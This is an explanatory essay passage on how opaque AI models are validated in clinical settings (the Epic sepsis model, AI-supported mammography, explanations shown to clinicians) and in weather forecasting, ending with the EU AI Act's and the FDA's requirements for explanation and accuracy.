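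Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the model on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospitals and found an AUC of 0.63. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays, and the model missed 1,709 of them, or 67 percent. It raised alerts for 6,971 stays, or 18 percent, and only about one alert in eight was correct. The model flagged the other 843 sepsis cases, but doctors gave 660 of those patients antibiotics in time anyway, so an alert might have helped only the remaining 183.

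The two AUCs differ mainly because Epic and the Michigan researchers defined sepsis differently. According to University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic counted a case whenever a hospital billed for sepsis, and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model also used antibiotics as an input, so it was partly predicting that doctors would recognise a disease they were already treating, much as the kidney model may have detected doctors' worries through their urine-test orders. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, given its definition. But the claim that the model gave early warning of sepsis failed.

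Other hospitals also had trouble with the Epic sepsis model. Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024), in *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, report that it caught 14.7 percent of cases in two county emergency departments and gave a median warning of zero minutes. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83. The University of Michigan paused the alerts in April 2020 after nurses reported too many of them, according to Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*.

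### The second version

Epic released a new version of its sepsis model in 2022. The new version used boosted decision trees instead of logistic regression, defined sepsis by clinical criteria instead of billing codes, and let hospitals retrain it on their own patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared the two versions on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) tested the new version on another 198,494 visits at the Mass General Brigham hospitals.

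| Test | Version | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Epic's own figures | 1 | 0.76 to 0.83 |
| University of Michigan, 2018–2019 | 1 | 0.63 |
| Four health systems, 2023–2025 | 1 | 0.65 to 0.84 |
| The same four health systems | 2 | 0.82 to 0.92 |
| Mass General Brigham, 2024, three definitions of sepsis | 2 | 0.85 to 0.94 |

The new version was better at all four health systems, but it still raises many false alarms. When Wong and colleagues set it to catch 60 percent of cases, between 74 and 87 percent of the patients it flagged did not have sepsis. The threshold for catching 60 percent was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory, so a score of 30 would trigger an alert at Michigan but not at Emory. Every hospital has to find its own threshold, even after retraining the model on its own patients.

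Doctors at the four health systems could see the alerts, which complicates the result. The study counted a patient as having sepsis only if a doctor had ordered cultures and antibiotics. If an alert prompted those orders, the patient became more likely to count as a case and the alert as correct. Dutta and colleagues avoided this problem by hiding the model's scores from clinicians. Using the same definition of sepsis, they found an AUC of 0.89. It fell to 0.75 when they kept only the scores from before a doctor first ordered a lactate test, a common step when doctors suspect sepsis. Some of the new version's accuracy seems to depend on suspicions that doctors already had.

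According to Epic, 731 hospitals were using the new version in August 2025, while more than 100 health care organisations still used the old one.

An AUC doesn't measure whether patients benefit, and the old version had a surprising success in one trial. At MetroHealth in Cleveland, Tarabichi and colleagues (2022) randomly assigned about 600 emergency patients to usual care or to usual care plus a sepsis warning sent to doctors and pharmacists. Patients in the second group received antibiotics after a median of 2.3 hours instead of 3.0. A poor predictor can apparently still be useful when a pharmacist follows up its alerts, although the trial was small and tested the model together with the staff's response to it.

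### The Swedish mammography trial

Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) tested AI in breast cancer screening in a much larger trial, reported in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. The researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to this standard procedure or to one in which software first assessed the images. The software determined whether one or two radiologists would read a scan, and helped them find suspicious areas. After 19 exclusions, there were 53,043 women in the AI group and 52,872 in the standard group (The ASCO Post, *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*).

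| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers detected at screening, as a share of all cancers found | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Healthy women correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Cancers diagnosed between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

The women were randomly assigned to the two groups, as in the painkiller trial, so the higher detection rate is probably an effect of the new procedure. This inference doesn't depend on how the procedure works, so nobody needed to know which features of an image the software used.

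The evidence on cancers diagnosed between screenings is weaker. The rate was 12 percent lower with AI, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 35 percent lower to 18 percent higher, so the difference was not statistically significant. Gommers and colleagues had planned only to show that the rate was no more than 20 percent higher with AI, and the trial narrowly met that target.

The published rates imply that radiologists found about 338 cancers at screening with AI and 262 without it, while about 82 cancers appeared between screenings in the AI group and 93 in the other group. Finding 76 more cancers early thus prevented perhaps 11 from appearing in the next two years. Some of the others might have appeared later, and some might never have caused harm, in which case the women received treatment they didn't need. Further rounds of screening could help show how many there were of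 each kind. The trial does not yet show that AI saves lives.

Randomisation also establishes the effect only for the people and procedures in the trial. In the United States, one radiologist usually reads a mammogram, so a hospital there would be comparing the software with a different procedure. Breast density, scanners and radiologists' skill also differ between countries. The trial's results make success elsewhere more likely, but a hospital that relies on them assumes that these differences don't matter much.

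A trial's results may also not apply to later versions of the software. Hall (2026), in *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact*, identifies the software as Transpara 1.7.0. Women joined the trial in 2021 and 2022, and the results on cancers between screenings appeared in January 2026. A company can replace its model more than once in that time. Unlike a drug, whose molecule stays the same, a retrained network may fail on different scans than the version tested. Researchers could run a new version on the trial's stored images, since they know which women had cancer. That would check its accuracy cheaply, provided that the company had not trained it on those images, but it would not show how radiologists respond to its mistakes.

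### Explanations shown to clinicians

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour et al., 2023) tested whether explanations help doctors notice such mistakes. In the study, 457 clinicians from 13 US states read short descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, viewed their chest X-rays, and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. The AI predictions they saw came from either an ordinary model or deliberately biased ones. Half of the clinicians also saw images highlighting the parts of the X-ray that had influenced the model.

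| | Clinicians' accuracy |
|---|---|
| No AI | 73.0% |
| Ordinary model, no explanation | 75.9% |
| Ordinary model with explanation | 77.4% |
| Biased model, no explanation | 61.7% |
| Biased model with explanation | 63.9% |

The biased models did far more harm than the ordinary model did good, and explanations did not significantly change that harm. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that the explanations explicitly highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. An engineer looking for bias might have recognised the problem at once, but clinicians trying to make a diagnosis did not.

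Language models can give explanations in words, which might work better. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026), 101 US radiologists each diagnosed 20 cases, with or without advice from GPT-4. Radiologists who saw a step-by-step explanation were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw only the suggested diagnosis.

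However, prompting GPT-4 for step-by-step reasoning also changed its diagnoses. They were right in 80 percent of cases with the reasoning and in 75 percent without, so some radiologists received better advice. The step-by-step explanations still showed a benefit in an analysis that adjusted for this. When Spitzer and colleagues kept only the cases in which all versions of the advice were right or all were wrong, the benefit was no longer significant, though this left fewer cases. The explanations also did not clearly protect radiologists from bad advice. When both the diagnosis and the reasoning were wrong, about 30 percent followed the advice, whether they had seen the full reasoning or only the standard answer.

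Supporting evidence can even make doctors less critical. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), advice from a language model raised the accuracy of 46 physicians from 70.8 to 82.6 percent. When the advice included a citation, physicians who were initially wrong accepted a correct answer 77 percent of the time, up from 34 percent without one. But physicians who were initially right resisted an incorrect answer only 35 percent of the time, down from 92 percent.

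Results vary on whether explaining an AI's reading of an image helps doctors. The 2026 review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment in which AI raised the accuracy of 35 neurosurgeons reading brain scans from 82.5 to 87.7 percent. Highlighting the relevant areas added less than one percentage point, which was not significant. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, explanations raised the accuracy of 76 dermatologists from 79.9 to 82.7 percent, although 20 of them did worse. Explanations may help more when they use the features that specialists already look for. None of these studies shows that an explanation can make an unreliable model safe.

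### AI weather forecasts

Weather forecasters can check an unexplained model far more often than doctors can. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) has long used a physics-based model that calculates how air, heat and moisture will move. In late February 2025, it also began issuing single forecasts from a neural network, and in early July it added a version that gives a range of possible forecasts.

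The network, known as AIFS, learned from decades of reconstructed global weather. It uses the recent state of the atmosphere to calculate the state six hours later, then uses that result to calculate the next six hours, and so on. Its developers did not write the equations of motion into it, but it still depends on physics for its starting point, an estimate of the whole atmosphere that a conventional physics-based system produces from the latest observations.

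Every forecast is a test on data that did not exist during training, which rules out most kinds of leakage. A fault can also become visible within days, whereas the kidney team has to wait five years. According to ECMWF's *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback*, the network's errors were 5 to 15 percent smaller than the physics-based model's for most variables up to 15 days ahead. The network was substantially better at predicting the paths of tropical cyclones but tended to underestimate their intensity. ECMWF said in a workshop presentation that its staff also keep a list of known faults, including spurious snowfall.

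ECMWF still runs its physics-based model, which has a finer resolution than its data-driven one (9 kilometres compared with 31). In *Newsletter No. 187* (2026), it says it wants to combine the two approaches, not replace physical modelling.

### Record-breaking weather

A model's average accuracy over ordinary days may hide failures on the few days when a forecast matters most. Physics gives forecasters a reason to expect that their equations will also hold in unprecedented heat, but a network has no examples of such heat in its training data. Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested three AI models on temperatures and winds beyond the local records of 1979 to 2017. *Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) summarises their results: the AI models underestimated how often records would be broken and by how much, and their errors were larger when records were broken by wider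 margins. Zhang and colleagues concluded that such models have a structural difficulty with unprecedented conditions.

Three papers from October 2026 dispute this, largely because of how the comparison treated uncertainty. Suppose tomorrow's temperature is equally likely to be 36 or 42 degrees, and the record is 41. A network trained to minimise its squared error will predict the average, 39, so it will not forecast a record even though there is a 50% chance of one. A single run of a physics-based model simulates one possible day, so it will sometimes forecast 42 degrees.

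Scoring forecasts only on days when a record fell is misleading because it ignores false alarms. A forecaster who predicted 42 degrees every day would look perfect on those days. In *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?*, Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared three AI models with ECMWF's physics-based model. The physics-based model tended to do best when they counted only the extremes that occurred, while the AI models generally did better on scores that also penalised false alarms. The AI models mostly failed by missing extremes, and the physics-based model by predicting extremes that didn't happen, so the ranking depends on which mistake matters more.

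A fairer test uses models that produce many possible forecasts, from which a probability can be calculated. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) compares two such AI models with ECMWF's 2022 physics-based forecasts. It uses the Brier score, which is based on the squared difference between the forecast probability of an event and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. For record heat three days ahead, the AI models' scores were 21 and 24 percent better than those of the physics-based forecasts.

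They also counted the records that were hotter than all of a model's possible forecasts. These made up 39 to 45 percent of records for the physics-based forecasts and 9 to 21 percent for the AI models, depending on how far ahead the forecast was. A standard statistical correction reduced the physics-based figure to between 9 and 16 percent, though the AI models still had better overall scores for extremes. Many weather services make such corrections before issuing a forecast, so the practical advantage of AI is smaller than the raw comparison suggests.

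Van Velthoven and colleagues also looked at events that broke records by wider margins. The advantage of AI models grew with the margin for heat, but for wind it shrank at wider margins and longer lead times. Some rankings of older AI models reversed when the researchers checked forecasts against a different reconstruction of the weather. Both they and Wessel and colleagues tested probability forecasts only for 2022, and neither group tested ECMWF's own network. In June, the ECMWF researchers Gascón, Haiden and Vannière (2026, *Forecasting extremes*) still described the skill of AI models on extremes as an open question.

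The tendency to underestimate cyclones may not be permanent either. Human Progress' *AI extends lead time for global tropical cyclone forecasts* reproduces the summary of a paper on WeatherNext Cyclones, a model trained on both historical storms and general weather data. For storms from 2023 to 2025, the model's forecasts of track, intensity and size were as good as those that leading operational models made a day or more later.

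The evidence on extremes therefore favours AI for heat and is mixed for wind, but it can't guarantee how AI will perform on the rarest events. By the rule of three, showing that a system misses fewer than one deadly heatwave in 100 takes about 300 heatwaves without a miss. Forecasters can collect cases worldwide, but neighbouring places share the same heatwave, so thousands of broken heat records may provide only a few dozen independent tests.

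### Rudin's case for interpretable models

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019) that people should avoid black box models wherever they can. She objects that post-hoc explanations must sometimes be wrong about the model, and users can't tell when. She prefers models that people can read from the start.

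Rudin denies that using an interpretable model usually reduces accuracy when the inputs are meaningful quantities such as age or blood pressure. Her best-known example is COMPAS, a proprietary program that US courts have used to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. A model with three rules was about as accurate as COMPAS. It predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, and for anyone with more than three. Rudin reasons that when many different models fit the data almost equally well, at least one is likely to be simple.

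A case from the 1990s, which Caruana and colleagues described in 2015, shows how reading a model can prevent harm. Researchers wanted to predict which patients with pneumonia were likely to die, so that hospitals could send the others home. A readable model had learned that asthma lowers the risk. The pattern was real in the records, and a test on held-out records would have confirmed it, because hospitals sent asthma patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where the extra treatment lowered their risk of dying. Sending them home because of their low scores could have killed them. The most accurate model was a neural network, but the researchers decided not to use it, since it might have learned the same pattern and others that nobody could see.

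### London's comparison with drugs

The philosopher Alex John London made nearly the opposite case in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019). Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for most of a century before anyone knew how it worked, and they still don't know exactly why lithium stabilises mood. They accept these drugs because of evidence that they help. Plausible mechanisms have also misled them. In the 1980s, doctors gave some heart attack survivors drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats, which they thought would prevent sudden death, until a randomised trial found that more of the treated patients died. London concluded that people should judge a medical model by its tested accuracy in a specific use, and not prefer a less accurate one because they can explain it. His position is close to reliabilism, the view that a reliable process can justify a result without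 an explanation.

The Swedish trial and the weather forecasts support London's argument. Radiologists found more cancers with software they could not explain, and forecasters see daily evidence that an unexplained network beats equations they understand. Rudin's claim about accuracy is also less convincing for images, where a single pixel means nothing on its own. She has helped develop networks that compare parts of a scan with examples a doctor can inspect, but these have not been tested in a trial like the Swedish one.

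The sepsis model is harder to assign to either side. Its first version was a logistic regression, normally one of the easiest kinds of model to interpret. Rudin counts any proprietary model as a black box, whatever its form, and the secrecy mattered here because an outside expert who saw antibiotics among the inputs would probably have asked about them. But the expert could not have learned from the formula that Epic had used billing codes to define sepsis. The second version is more accurate and harder to interpret, but Epic changed the definition of sepsis and the training data at the same time, so the more complex method may have contributed nothing to the improvement.

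London's argument does not excuse the hospitals, since they adopted the model before anyone had adequately tested it for their purpose. Most published prediction models likewise go untested outside the place where they were developed. The case also weakens the comparison with drugs. Lithium is chemically the same in Michigan and Atlanta, but the same sepsis score meant different things at hospitals in the two places, so one good trial establishes less about a model than about a drug.

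The experiments with clinicians count against post-hoc explanations, as Rudin would expect, but they did not test models that people can read directly. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh et al., 2021) tested such models, though with members of the public estimating apartment prices. People who could see how a simple model worked were worse at noticing its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much to look at.

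Reading a model seems most valuable before anyone uses it, when an expert has time to look for patterns like the one about asthma. The expert may find a reason to reject the model before it puts a patient at risk. But reading a model can't show that using it will help. Showing that requires a trial or a long record of forecasts.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act of 2024 sets requirements for both explanation and accuracy in systems it classes as high-risk. Developers must make these systems transparent enough for users to interpret the output and use it properly. Where applicable, the instructions must include information that helps to explain the output. Developers must also achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, state that level in the instructions, and monitor the system once it is on the market. The Act sets no minimum accuracy and does not require a randomised trial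 or a model that people can read.

These obligations are not yet in force. European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published on July 24, postponed them. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) gives the new dates:

- December 2, 2027, for uses that the Act lists itself, which include emergency triage of patients. Systems already on the market by then are exempt unless someone substantially modifies them later, but any system intended for use by public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030.
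- August 2, 2028, for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, which include medical devices.

For most of the listed uses, the Act also gives people a right to an explanation when a decision based on the system significantly harms them. The organisation that used the system must explain the system's role and the main reasons for the decision, which is much less than explaining how a network reached its output. The right does not cover systems that are high-risk only because they are medical devices.

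The rules for medical devices may change again before 2028. Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* (2026) explains that the provisional agreement of May 2026, which preceded the July amendments, kept these devices in the high-risk class. But Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine* reports that the European Commission proposed in December 2025 to exempt them from the Act's high-risk requirements and rely mainly on medical device law. That law already requires manufacturers to provide clinical evidence that a device is safe and performs as intended.

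### What the US Food and Drug Administration requires

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has no general rule that people must be able to explain a medical device's output. It asks for evidence that the device is safe and effective, and for more evidence when the risk is higher. For most AI devices, the manufacturer does this by showing that the product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. Tests on stored images or records are often enough to show this, so a product can reach hospitals without a trial like the Swedish one. Since 2022, the law has also let manufacturers get planned updates approved in advance if they specify what they will change and how they will test it.

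Explanation matters more in deciding whether the FDA regulates a program at all. Under a 2016 law, software that advises clinicians is not a medical device if it meets several conditions. For example, it must not analyse medical images, and clinicians must be able to review the basis for its recommendations independently, so that they don't rely primarily on the software. In January 2026 the FDA revised its guidance on this exemption and relaxed its approach to some programs that offer a single recommendation. Showing clinicians the reasons for a program's advice can help a company avoid having to prove that the program works. The exemption is based on the assumption that clinicians will use those reasons to catch mistakes, but the physicians who saw citations became less likely to reject a wrong answer.
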